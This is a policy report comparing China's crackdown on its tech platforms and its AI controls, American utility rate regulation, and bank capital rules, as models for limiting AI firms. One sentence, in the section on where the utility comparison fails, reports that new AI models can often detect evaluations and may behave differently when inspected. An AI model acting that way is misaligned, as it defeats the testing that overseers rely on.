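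Governments never propose some limits, as Lindblom argued, and share prices cannot reveal those limits. Texas may offer a better test than Washington because Hinojosa has promised a moratorium, investors have shown her what they think of it, and she takes office in January.

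## China's crackdown on its internet platforms

Chinese internet shares fell for most of two years after the government began cracking down on the companies in late 2020, whereas American AI shares slumped for about a week in November 2026. The Chinese government did not risk losing an election, and investors had no super PACs to fund and little hope of winning in court. The case therefore gives some idea of how far a determined government can go and what eventually makes it stop.

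### The campaign, 2020 to 2023

The first target was Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba that runs the payment app Alipay. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, criticised China's financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later, 48 hours before trading was due to begin, regulators made Ant call off a $37 billion share sale that would have been the largest in history.

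Western newspapers mostly attributed the halt to Ma's speech, but regulators also had a legitimate reason for it. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans and kept about 2% of them on its own books, so other lenders and investors would have borne nearly all the losses if borrowers stopped paying. The day before the halt, regulators proposed that online lenders be required to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Under that rule, Ant would have been worth much less than its new shareholders were about to pay.

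A week later the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's antitrust authority, published draft rules for internet platforms. Companies including Tencent, Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan lost $260 billion of market value in two days, according to Fortune (2020). Later that month officials summoned 27 internet companies and lectured them on monopoly and counterfeit goods, as Lilian Zhang recounts in *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown*.

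On 24 December 2020 SAMR, China's market regulator, opened an investigation into Alibaba over a practice that merchants called "pick one from two". Alibaba pressed merchants to sell only on its sites and punished those who also sold on JD.com or Pinduoduo by ranking their products lower in its search results. In April 2021 SAMR ordered Alibaba to stop, fined it 18.23 billion yuan ($2.78 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, and required it to report on its own conduct every year for three years. Meituan, a food delivery company, later paid a fine of 3% of its domestic revenue for similar conduct.

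Didi, the largest Chinese ride-hailing company, sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Within days the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, opened a security review and told app stores to remove Didi's app. Existing customers could keep using it, but the company could not sign up new ones. Officials then asked Didi to leave the New York exchange, and its shares fell more than 60%, according to The Standard's *Tech billionaires feel the blows*. Didi left in June 2022 and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion the following month. Its app returned to app stores in January 2023.

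The harshest measure came in July 2021, when Beijing barred companies from making a profit by tutoring children in the school curriculum. Alibaba had to change how it treated merchants, but the tutoring companies had to give up their main business. Officials wanted to ease the pressure on pupils and reduce the cost of tutoring, which they partly blamed for the falling birth rate. By September New Oriental, the largest provider of private education, had lost $7.4 billion in market value, Daily Sabah reported. In August the government also limited under-18s to three hours of video games a week, which hurt Tencent.

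The campaign ended with Ant, its first target, which the central bank fined $984 million on 7 July 2023. With a penalty for Tencent, the fines came to more than $1 billion, and Chen and Liu (2023), in *Ant Group gets 'very manageable' $984 million fine*, took them as a sign that the crackdown was over. Alibaba's shares rose on the news. Ant then offered to buy back some of its shares at a valuation 75% below that of its planned listing, according to Murdoch and Zhu (2023), in *Alibaba and Tencent buoyed by hope of end to tech crackdown*.

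### Why enforcement swung from lax to harsh

For most of the 2010s the same agencies had left these companies almost entirely alone. Angela Zhang (2021), a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, tried to explain the reversal in *Agility Over Stability*. She compares Chinese policy to what engineers call bang-bang control, in which a controller switches between only two settings, like a heater that is either off or on full.

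In her account the outcome depends on four groups. China's top leaders are very powerful, but they are generalists with little time, so they leave most decisions to specialised agencies. The agencies know what the companies are doing, but their officials have careers to protect and gain nothing by attacking a national champion while national policy favours innovation. The companies lobby the leaders and exploit gaps between agencies. Members of the public might raise concerns, but censorship limits what they can say. The leaders therefore learn of problems slowly, and the problems grow until they threaten social stability. Then the leaders step in, and every agency has a reason to look tough at the same time.

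The second half of this account fits the events well. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi Jinping personally decided to stop Ant's listing. Within nine months the central bank, SAMR, the internet regulator and the education authorities had all acted against large companies, each under its own rules, so investors could not work out the total risk by reading any one law. Chinese law allows companies to challenge penalties in court, but none of the big platforms tried.

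The platform companies hurried to agree with the state. Alibaba publicly accepted its fine on the day it was announced. In September 2021, weeks after Xi called for "common prosperity", it promised 100 billion yuan to that cause, more than five times the fine. Zhang regards such alignment as self-protection. The alignment also makes the state's power hard to measure, because the companies gave up money that no agency had formally demanded.

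Zhang's theory explains the timing of the crackdown better than the choice of targets. It doesn't explain why tutoring companies lost their business while online retailers only had to drop a clause from their contracts. Some Western commentators preferred a simpler explanation, that the Communist Party wanted more control over private companies. The two explanations are compatible, and Zhang notes that the agencies came out of the campaign with more power and prestige. She traces such campaigns back to the Party's years of guerrilla war, well before Xi, and expected them to continue.

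### What it cost investors

The best-known total for the losses comes from a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *Beijing's Regulatory Crackdown Wipes $1.1 trln off Chinese Big Tech*, but Fortune (2021) and The Citizen published quite different totals.

| Source | Companies counted | Period | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune (2021) | China's technology giants | February 2021 peaks to early July 2021 | $823 billion |
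| The Citizen | All members of the Hang Seng Tech Index in Hong Kong | February 2021 peak to March 2022 | $2.1 trillion |
| Asharq Al-Awsat | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com, Hong Kong shares | November 2020 to July 2023 | $1.1 trillion |

All three figures are raw changes in market value, so they include the effects of everything that happened in the period, not just the crackdown. The first two also start from the shares' record high. The $1.1 trillion figure has the most sensible starting date, the month Ant's listing was cancelled, but it covers a long period that includes most of the pandemic and the collapse of China's property market.

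Event studies avoid much of this problem. Khoo, Lai and Tian ran one on Alibaba in *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga*. When SAMR announced its investigation, Alibaba's Hong Kong shares fell 8.6% to 18.2% more than market movements would predict, depending on the specification. When SAMR announced the record fine four months later, the shares gained as much as 7.3% in Hong Kong and 9.2% in New York. Alibaba's abnormal loss over the whole investigation was between 17% and 25%.

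Khoo and colleagues calculate that the fine made up only 4.2% of the market value Alibaba lost around the two announcements, and 1.8% of the loss over the longer period. Dividing the fine by those shares gives losses of about $66 billion and $154 billion. Fines make up about 16% of the loss in comparable European cases and 13% in American ones. To check whether the business itself had suffered, they also compared Alibaba with a "synthetic Alibaba" built from similar companies that SAMR had not investigated. Alibaba's gross profit margins were 7% to 9% lower.

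Zhao's *Regulating big tech in China* compares China with the West by measuring abnormal returns for Chinese and American internet platforms listed in New York or Hong Kong. It covers the start and end of antitrust investigations and the introduction of new antitrust laws. Over a seven-day window, Alibaba lost 8.5% when its investigation began and recovered when it ended. American platforms' shares barely moved when European or American authorities opened an investigation, and fell only when the outcome became known.

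The two studies disagree about why investors reacted. Zhao thinks they reacted at once in China because enforcement there is quick and its outcome fairly certain, whereas a Western case can drag on and fail. Khoo and colleagues think they reacted because the outcome was uncertain, since Chinese law gives little guidance on how to calculate a penalty and politics might influence it. Both could be right, because investors had good reason to be sure that Alibaba would lose but no idea how severe the penalty would be. The fine came as a relief because it ended that uncertainty.

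The studies agree that the end of Alibaba's case was bad news for similar companies. JD.com's abnormal return was negative when SAMR announced Alibaba's fine, presumably because the regulator was now free to investigate other companies. SAMR opened its Meituan case sixteen days later.

### How much of the fall was the crackdown?

Even $154 billion is only a little over a third of the market value Alibaba lost in 2021. By the figures in Caixin's *Chart of the Year* (2021), its value fell 57%, or about $415 billion, though that period only partly overlaps with the antitrust case. Pinduoduo fell further, by 67%, although Alibaba had the record fine. An event study of one investigation doesn't measure the effects of other parts of the campaign, which hurt every platform at once.

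The crackdown is the obvious main cause of the first half of the slump in Chinese shares, though high starting prices must have contributed. The American technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite rose about 21% in 2021, so the fall in Chinese shares had Chinese causes. The $823 billion loss was complete by the first week of July, before the property developer Evergrande began missing payments in September.

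By 2022, the fall in Chinese technology shares had too many other possible causes to be reliably attributed to the crackdown. Evergrande had defaulted, Shanghai spent about two months in lockdown, and rising interest rates pulled down technology shares everywhere, with the Nasdaq losing a third of its value. The United States was also threatening to expel Chinese companies from its exchanges unless American inspectors could see their auditors' files. Beijing agreed in August 2022 to give the inspectors access.

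*Analysing the Impact of China's Crackdown on Stock Market Performance* (Sharma, 2025), a student's paper, tries to separate these causes using regression analysis. It uses quarterly share prices for six companies from late 2017 to September 2023 and controls for profits, research spending, interest rates, house prices and the performance of a fund of Chinese shares. The crackdown had a significant negative effect on the six companies taken together. When each company was analysed separately, the effect was clear only for Meituan, while for Alibaba and JD.com it was negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

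Alibaba's result deserves little weight, because there are only about two dozen observations per company for six explanatory variables. The fund is also an awkward control, as the S&P 500 was for American AI shares, because Alibaba and Tencent are among its largest holdings. The crackdown variable covers every quarter from November 2020 on, so it also picks up the effects of lockdowns and delisting threats.

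### Why Beijing relented, and what lasted

On 16 March 2022, with the Hang Seng Tech Index down about 65% from its peak, Vice-Premier Liu He chaired a meeting that promised market-friendly policies and a prompt end to the platform campaign. The index rose 22% that day. Investors evidently could get the attention of a government that holds no competitive elections, but only after thirteen months and about $2 trillion in losses.

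The promise supported prices only briefly, and by October the index was below its March low. The government became fully conciliatory only as the economy weakened. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China Ends Crackdown on Fintech, Shifts to Supervising Industry* lists a slow recovery from the pandemic, weak consumer spending, rising youth unemployment and tension with the United States among Beijing's reasons for courting private business. In July 2023 the state planning agency praised Tencent and Alibaba for their contributions to innovation. Lindblom developed his theory of structural power for market democracies, but the mechanism seems to work in China too, because the Party needs private companies to hire people and worries about what unemployed graduates might do.

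Some effects lasted beyond the campaign. Alibaba gave up exclusive dealing, and in August 2024 SAMR said it was satisfied after three years of supervision. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when his voting share fell from more than 50% to about 6%. Ant had to restructure itself as a company under ordinary financial supervision, and the 2023 fine cleared the way for it to apply for a financial holding company licence, according to Insurance Journal's *China Ends Ant Group's Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M* (2023). Founders also grew quieter, with Ma largely disappearing from public life for a time and the founders of Pinduoduo and ByteDance giving up their top posts in 2021.

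The state also gained a less visible means of control. Sharma describes the spread of "golden shares", small government stakes in a company or its subsidiary that carry unusual rights, such as a say in board decisions or content. But he also reports that officials have eased the restrictions on tutoring and gaming without announcing it, since an announcement would have meant admitting that Xi had made a mistake.

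The effect on start-ups is harder to establish. Sharma repeats a claim that the number of new firms fell from over 51,000 in 2018 to 260 in 2024. China registers millions of businesses a year, so these figures must cover a much narrower group. They appear to come from a private database that adds many start-ups only once they raise money, and so undercounts recent years. Venture funding did fall, and the crackdown gave investors a reason to hold back, because venture funds make money by selling their stakes and a New York listing no longer looked like a safe way to do so after Didi. But American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI and chip companies, in force since January 2025, also discouraged investment.

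### How Beijing treats its AI companies

In February 2025 Xi met private entrepreneurs including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek. A week later Alibaba announced that it would invest 380 billion yuan in computing and AI over three years. Beijing had decided that it needed these companies, but it still controlled them tightly, particularly their dealings with foreigners.

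Chips are the clearest example. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told Alibaba and others to stop testing one of Nvidia's chips and cancel their orders for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. When Washington later allowed exports of a better chip, the H200, Beijing held them back because it wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese processors.

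By July 2026 the shortage was slowing the training of new models, and Beijing relaxed the limit a little. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that companies could apply for H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". In November about 600,000 H200s, three times the reported ceiling, were still in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

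This is one of the few cases of a government limiting its own AI developers' access to compute against their wishes. Small quantities of restricted chips still reached the mainland through intermediaries, and by late October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan there, about three times its price a year earlier. The increase suggests that the chips remained hard to get. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia product that the rules allowed.

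Beijing has also blocked a foreign takeover. Manus, which makes AI agents, closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. In December Meta bought it for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued a one-line order that prohibited the investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). By then Meta had closed the purchase and integrated Manus's operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

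The order relied on 2021 rules that let the government review foreign investment for threats to national security. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that Chinese regulators look at where a company's technology, staff and data came from, even if the company has since moved to Singapore. Meta complied and had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June, according to Lee (2026) in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. In August, Manus announced that it would resume independent operations (CNA, 2026). Meta's apps are blocked in China, but Chinese exporters bought more than $18 billion of its advertising in 2024, so it could have lost revenue by refusing.

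Manus moved abroad, as American companies have only threatened to do, but it remained within Beijing's reach. Beijing has since made it harder for people to leave. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. National rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on citizens who break technology export regulations, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month officials told some executives that their spouses and children also needed permission to travel abroad.

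These controls all restrict the movement of chips, companies or people across the border. A developer must also pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public, but the assessment is largely about political content. None of these rules is meant to slow the development of more capable AI. The chip limit slows it anyway, and Beijing loosened the limit when this began to show.

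### A strong state or an unreliable one?

Most of the campaign's measures meet the test for a binding limit. Alibaba stopped a profitable practice, Didi could not sign up new customers for eighteen months, and tutoring companies lost most of their business. The owners' losses were large even by the cautious event-study estimates. The effects varied much more in how long they lasted. Ma has not regained control of Ant, while the pressure on platforms in general eased after about two and a half years.

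In return for their owners' obedience, the state protected Alibaba and Tencent from foreign rivals through its internet censorship system, the Great Firewall, which helped both companies grow. But they already had that protection before the crackdown, so it did not compensate the owners for the new limits, and the crackdown fully counts as discipline.

Admirers of the campaign conclude that a government with enough authority can make the country's richest companies do what it wants, and that investors will put up with it. SAMR also moved quickly, finishing its Alibaba case in under four months, whereas American antitrust cases against technology companies have taken years. Alibaba probably would not have made its voluntary pledge of 100 billion yuan if it had expected a court to protect it.

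The opposing view starts from a classic paper, Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). It argues that lenders trusted the English crown more after the revolution of 1688 because Parliament and the courts could now stop the king from breaking his promises. The crown could therefore borrow far more, and English government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. On this reasoning, a ruler whom nobody can restrain is weaker in one important respect, because nobody believes his promises to stop.

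Admirers of China's crackdown understate the harm caused by uncertainty about how far it would go. Alibaba's shares rose when its fine was announced, which suggests that part of the earlier loss reflected fear of something worse. That part of the loss benefited neither investors nor the merchants whom SAMR, China's market regulator, set out to protect. Beijing also had to announce the end of the campaign more than once before investors believed it. Still, the fear probably made companies obey faster, and a government that cared only about obedience might think the harm justified.

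For AI, the lax half of Zhang's cycle may be the more serious weakness. In her account, regulators keep quiet while a technology is in favour and act once the damage is visible, but a dangerous model needs to be stopped before it does harm. The strict half has drawbacks too. According to Bloomberg reporting summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026), the travel rules may push ambitious Chinese researchers to leave early in their careers, before Beijing considers them important enough to keep.

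## Regulated prices and returns for utilities

American electricity, gas and water companies are regulated much more closely than Chinese platform companies were in 2021, yet cautious investors buy their shares for safety. Public commissions set the utilities' prices, and courts limit how low the commissions can go. A Chinese platform company in 2021 could not tell how much the state would take or when it would stop.

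### The bargain

In most American states, one company has the exclusive right to deliver electricity, gas or water in a given area. This saves money because a second set of wires or pipes along the same street would nearly double the cost and add little. In exchange, the company must serve every customer who asks, and a public utility commission, usually appointed by the governor, sets its prices and standards of service and decides whether it may build a large new plant.

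The industry helped design the arrangement. In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago Edison, told other electricity executives that they should ask for state control of their prices in return for exclusive territories. He wanted to eliminate competitors and feared that cities would take over the companies. New York and Wisconsin gave commissions these powers in 1907, and most states followed. The commissions' control was incomplete, and in 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the holding companies that owned many utilities.

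Commissions set prices in a rate case, which resembles a trial and usually takes most of a year. Connecticut's commission, the Public Utilities Regulatory Authority or PURA, describes the process in its 2023 annual report. PURA staff audit the company's accounts, send it written questions and cross-examine its experts. The commission then works out how much the company may collect from customers:

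**allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + allowed return × invested capital**

Suppose a company has operating costs of $3 billion, depreciation of $0.5 billion, taxes of $0.3 billion and $10 billion of invested capital, which regulators call the rate base. With an allowed return of 8%, it may collect $4.6 billion a year. If the commission cuts the return to 7%, investors lose $100 million a year.

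Shareholders bear all of that loss, because lenders receive fixed interest. If half of the $10 billion is debt at 6%, lenders get $300 million either way. Shareholders' profit falls from $500 million to $400 million, and their return on equity falls from 10% to 8%. Rate cases are therefore mostly disputes over the return on equity, which averaged 9.74% for American electric utilities in 2024.

### The floor under the return

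The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without paying for it, and courts treat a regulated price that is far too low as a taking. In *Bluefield Water Works & Improvement Company v. Public Service Commission* (1923), a West Virginia water company complained that the state commission had allowed it a return of only 6%. The US Supreme Court agreed that 6% was inadequate and said that a reasonable return can become too high or too low as markets change. A utility may expect to earn roughly what investors earn elsewhere at similar risk, but it has no right to the profits of a speculative venture.

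The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Power Commission et al. v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944) gave regulators more freedom. The federal commission had allowed Hope a 6.5% return when the company wanted at least 8%, and the Court upheld the order. Since then, judges have looked at a decision's total effect on the company, not the method used to calculate it, and a challenger must show convincingly that the result is unreasonable. The rates must let the company pay its costs, stay financially sound and attract new capital.

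The last of these conditions makes Lindblom's structural power a legal right, because a commission must set a return high enough to keep investment coming. Investors accept the cap on their profits because the same rules protect them from severe losses and because customers cannot leave.

The legal minimum return is lower than utilities would like. When PURA, Connecticut's utility regulator, allowed the water company Aquarion a return of 8.70%, it cited the U.S. Supreme Court's requirement of a fair return and still ordered a cut in rates. Connecticut's Supreme Court upheld that cut in July 2025, according to the Connecticut Office of Consumer Counsel's *Consumer Counsel Applauds Historic Consumer Victory in Aquarion Supreme Court Decision* (2025).

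### The incentive to overbuild

The formula gives investors a return on capital but only reimburses the company's other costs. In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a company gains by using more capital than it needs if its allowed return is higher than the return its investors require. Suppose investors require 7% and the commission allows 8%. An unnecessary $1 billion plant then earns them $10 million a year more than they could get elsewhere, while customers pay $80 million a year for the return, plus depreciation.

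The effect reverses if the allowed return is too low, because new investment then loses money for shareholders and the company neglects its network. Utilities argue that this is the real danger. Aaronson (2026), a former secretary of the council through which the power industry and government coordinate on security, wrote in *Don't gut the utility model just as we need it most* that cutting returns would make the grid more fragile without lowering bills.

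The dispute is therefore about what return investors require, which nobody can observe directly but which can be inferred from share prices. If investors expected a utility to earn just what they required, its shares would be worth about as much as the capital invested in it. Utility shares usually trade well above that, which suggests that commissions have allowed higher returns than investors require.

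In California, cutting utilities' authorised rate of return did little on its own to limit their profits. In December 2025 the California Public Utilities Commission cut the return on equity of PG&E, the state's largest electric utility, from 10.28% to 9.98%, and made similar cuts for the other big utilities. The companies had asked for between 11.25% and 11.75%, but their shares barely moved (Chediak and Ma, 2025, *California Cuts PG&E’s and Edison’s Profits for Grid Investments*). Commissioner Darcie Houck pointed out that the commission had recently approved large additions to the rate base, the investment on which utilities earn their return. According to Utility Dive, these additions raised the companies' total authorised return by $840 million despite the lower percentage.

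### Commissions that side with the companies

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and run it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026), an editorial in the Ohio newspaper The Vindicator, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares. In 40 years the board never let a new airline join the major carriers.

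Utilities have an advantage before a commission because they appear year after year, know their own costs, and can charge customers for much of the expense of arguing their case. Commissioners who need the company to maintain service may also come to see its problems as their own. But utility investors do lose cases, and a long fight in Connecticut shows how they can lose and how they can respond.

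In 2023 two gas companies owned by Avangrid, Connecticut Natural Gas and Southern Connecticut Gas, asked PURA to let them collect over $60 million more from customers. The next year PURA instead cut their revenue by $24 million and $11 million, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Statement Regarding PURA Draft Decision* (2026). PURA also required them to return $120 million to customers. Hartford Business Journal's *PURA cuts rates of 2 gas utilities* reported that the companies objected, saying the cuts exceeded their previous year's net income and would lead to credit downgrades. A downgrade raises a utility's interest bill, which the formula eventually passes on to customers, so the threat of one puts pressure on a commission as well as on shareholders.

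The companies appealed, alleging that PURA's chair, Marissa Gillett, was biased against them, and sought her emails and phone records. In September 2025 the state's lawyers offered to send the case back to PURA without her. She resigned two days later, five months after legislators confirmed her for a second term. CT Mirror (2025) quoted supporters who blamed a campaign of bullying by the utilities. However, published emails had cast doubt on what she had told legislators about her control of PURA's staff, which gave her opponents grounds for criticism beyond their lawsuits.

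PURA became more generous for a while. In two cases decided that autumn, it allowed utilities more than Gillett's drafts had proposed (CT Mirror, 2025). The electric company United Illuminating was allowed $450.8 million, up from $413.5 million in the draft, according to Vardi (2025) of the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group critical of utilities.

PURA still reaffirmed the gas companies' rate cuts in September 2026, closing cases it had had to reopen because of "procedural errors" by Gillett (Moritz 2026, *After gas companies' appeal, PURA again orders rate cuts*). Its July drafts had made the cuts slightly deeper. This is hard to explain as simple capture, because the commission reached the same conclusion without the chair whom the companies had accused of bias. Two months later the companies announced that they would seek another $213 million (Connecticut Daily Intel 2026,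 *CNG and Southern Connecticut Gas plan 19% and 25% rate increases*). Because companies can always file again, a regulator has to defend its limits on rates every few years.

### Who pays for useless plant

Commissions don't have to let a utility charge customers for everything it has spent. In July 2026 PURA, Connecticut's utility regulator, refused $500 million of the $1.36 billion that the electric company Eversource wanted from customers for storm costs, according to the Connecticut Office of Consumer Counsel's *Consumer Counsel Statement on Unanimous Decision Cutting Eversource Storm Request* (2026). Aquarion's appeal was partly about $42.1 million of investment that PURA had left out of its rate base, according to a court librarian's summary (Berardino, in *Administrative Law Supreme Court Opinion*).

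It is harder to decide who should pay when a change in the rules makes a sound investment unprofitable. In the 1990s several states let customers choose their electricity supplier, and expensive power stations built under the old system could no longer cover their costs. The companies said they had built the stations with the state's approval, in return for a promise that customers would pay. Critics replied that shareholders had been earning more than government bonds paid because they were taking risks. California mostly sided with the companies, and its 1996 law let them collect an estimated $28 billion from customers.

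Courts have not required states to compensate utilities' owners for every failed investment. In *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989), the US Supreme Court let Pennsylvania refuse to charge customers for nuclear plants that two utilities had sensibly planned and later cancelled. The sums were small enough that the companies' overall returns remained adequate. States have usually compensated owners anyway, because they want utilities to build more plants.

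### How much it costs investors

Refunds and rate cuts are binding, since the company has to send the money back. Shareholders' losses are visible when a decision surprises them. On 6 October 2021, Arizona's commission voted to cut the allowed return on equity of the state's largest electric utility from 10% to 8.7%. The next day, shares in its parent company, Pinnacle West, fell more than 8% in heavy trading, according to Good (2021). The company lost roughly $700 million in market value. An administrative law judge had recommended 9.16%, so investors had expected a smaller cut.

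The system of regulation has lasted more than a century, but individual decisions are much less durable. After an appeal, Arizona's commission raised the return to 8.9% in 2023, and the following year, with new members, it allowed 9.55%. Investors who stayed invested through those years recovered most of the lost return.

The state has also given utilities a great deal in exchange, including exclusive territories and a guaranteed floor. Insull wanted this bargain, so utility regulation as a whole is not discipline in the strict sense. But an individual cut like Arizona's is discipline, because the state gave the owners nothing new in return.

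The terms may now be getting worse for investors. *Utility profits in the crosshairs amid affordability concerns* (Trabish, 2026) describes efforts in several states to reduce allowed returns. Utilities asked for a record $31 billion of rate increases in 2025, according to *Gridlocked* (2026), a report by Groundwork Collaborative that favours public ownership of power companies. After the November elections, Ann Rendahl, president of the national association of utility commissioners, told colleagues that newly elected leaders were "questioning our foundational regulatory approaches" (Howland, 2026, *Inside the 'pressure cooker'*).

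### Proposals to regulate AI firms as utilities

Sam Altman has said he foresees intelligence becoming a utility, like electricity or water. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) argued from the left that AI models resemble electric infrastructure. Bridge Michigan reported in June 2026 that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, had called for public ownership of AI companies and utility-style regulation. A spokesman for Mallory McMorrow, one of his rivals, objected that Michigan's utility regulation was "slow, often unaccountable, and somehow always more expensive" (The Manchester Mirror, 2026).

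Sitaraman (2026), a law professor at Vanderbilt University, gives the most careful legal account in *AI as a Public Utility*. He points out that American law has treated many businesses as utilities, including railways, banks, airlines and blacksmiths. These businesses tended to provide a service that other businesses depended on, in markets where competition worked badly because one or a few firms could serve everybody most cheaply, the service became more valuable as more people used it, or customers found it hard to switch. Under this test, an AI company could qualify without having a local monopoly.

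Sitaraman also notes that utility law aimed to speed up the growth of the industries it regulated and to prevent destructive competition. That makes it an odd model for people who want AI to slow down. A utility's duty to serve everyone can also conflict with limits on AI deployment, since a safety regulator may want a company to turn some customers away.

Sitaraman directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre whose collected work, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, includes several proposals on fairness between businesses. *AI Neutrality* (January 2026) proposes preventing model developers from favouring some start-ups over others. *After the AI Crash* (March 2026) recommends that Congress consider utility-style rules, among other reforms, if AI investment collapses. The timing makes sense because an industry that has just crashed has less investment to withhold.

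Licensing proposals address the concern about danger more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. A 2026 package from Senator Mark Warner would make companies give the government access to frontier models before release, a requirement that the law firm King & Spalding calls the first federal mandate of its kind. Access alone is weaker than a licence, because unless the law also lets officials refuse permission, a company can release a model over their objections.

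### Where the comparison fails

Utility regulation depends on technology that changes slowly. A commission can spend a year on a rate case because a power line lasts about 40 years. AI chips may be worth little after five years. On $100 billion of power lines, depreciation is $2.5 billion a year and an 8% return is $8 billion. On $100 billion of chips, the return is the same in the first year, but depreciation is $20 billion. Most of the argument in an AI rate case would therefore be about how long chips last, which the companies know far more about than any commission does.

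Growth causes a similar problem because commissions normally set rates from a company's costs and sales in a single year. According to Groundwork Collaborative, American electricity demand grew by less than 15% between 2000 and 2019, so one year was a good guide to the next. But in October 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was almost 18 times its 2025 total.

The service is also hard to measure. A commission can measure electricity in kilowatt-hours and count the minutes customers spend without power. AI companies charge by the amount of text a model processes, but the same amount is worth far more from a good model than from a poor one, and there is no unit for danger. Jacobin cites a 2025 report commissioned by California which found that new models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so unlike gas, they may behave differently when inspected.

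The most important difference is that frontier AI firms have no monopoly. If a commission allows a utility to charge for an idle plant, customers have to pay because they have no other supplier. If a commission let Anthropic raise its prices to pay for chips that a pause had left idle, its customers could move to Google. So the government could not promise AI investors the cost recovery that makes utility investors compliant unless it also protected existing companies from new competitors, as the Civil Aeronautics Board mistakenly did for airlines.

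AI investors would also lose far more than utility investors ever did. If a commission treated the roughly $250 billion that Anthropic held after its listing as its invested capital and allowed a 10% return, profits would be $25 billion a year. At 20 times profits, the company would be worth $500 billion, less than a third of its value in early December. The Constitution would probably not protect investors from this loss, since *Bluefield* gave utilities no right to speculative profits and *Hope* accepted that setting prices can reduce the value of a business. But shareholders with over $1 trillion at stake would fight harder than Pinnacle West's.

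Utility regulation suits data centres better than AI developers, because data centres are expensive, immobile and few. *State Utility Regulators Emerge as Key Gatekeepers for AI Data Center Expansion* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how commissions already influence where companies build them through decisions about electricity supply. The useful part of utility law for regulating model developers is the requirement to get permission before building. A commission can refuse a new power station without first calculating a fair profit, and a regulator could refuse a training run in the same way.

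A regulator would need expertise for this that few utility commissions have even in their own field. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking State Regulators in Climate and Affordability Agendas* (2026) argues that utility commissions need upgrading and in some cases redesigning. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for Congress to create a new expert agency, because the government keeps stretching laws written for other industries to cover AI. A new agency would still have to withstand the kind of attack seen in Connecticut, where the utilities used the regulator's procedural errors and private emails against her.

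## Capital requirements for banks

Banking supervisors require a minimum share of a bank's funding to come from its owners, but they mostly don't limit profits the way utility commissions do. Shareholders dislike both kinds of rule. Between 2023 and 2026, banks in the United States defeated an attempt to tighten the funding requirement, while UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, has so far been losing a similar fight.

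### What capital is

A bank funds its loans partly with debt, mostly customers' deposits, and partly with equity, which is the money shareholders have paid in plus the profits the bank has kept. Regulators call this equity "capital". A bank lends out its capital like any other money, although bankers often describe it as money they have to "set aside". The bank has to repay its debt but never its capital. When loans go bad, shareholders absorb the losses, and depositors or taxpayers lose money only after the equity runs out.

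Regulators compare a bank's equity with the riskiness of what it owns:

**capital ratio = equity ÷ risk-weighted assets**

Suppose a bank holds $100 billion each of US government bonds, home loans and company loans, with risk weights of zero, 50% and 100% respectively. Its risk-weighted assets are $150 billion. With $15 billion of equity, its capital ratio is 10%, although shareholders have funded only 5% of its total assets. Most disputes concern common equity tier 1 (CET1), a strict measure of capital that counts little except ordinary shareholders' money.

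### Why shareholders resist it

A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a 10% requirement needs $100 billion of equity. If the requirement rises to 12%, it needs $20 billion more, which it can get by selling new shares or paying smaller dividends. If its profit stays at $15 billion a year, its return on equity falls from 15% to 12.5%.

This calculation slightly overstates the fall in the return, because the new equity replaces $20 billion of debt. At 5% interest, the bank saves $1 billion a year, or about $0.8 billion after tax, so the return is closer to 13.2%.

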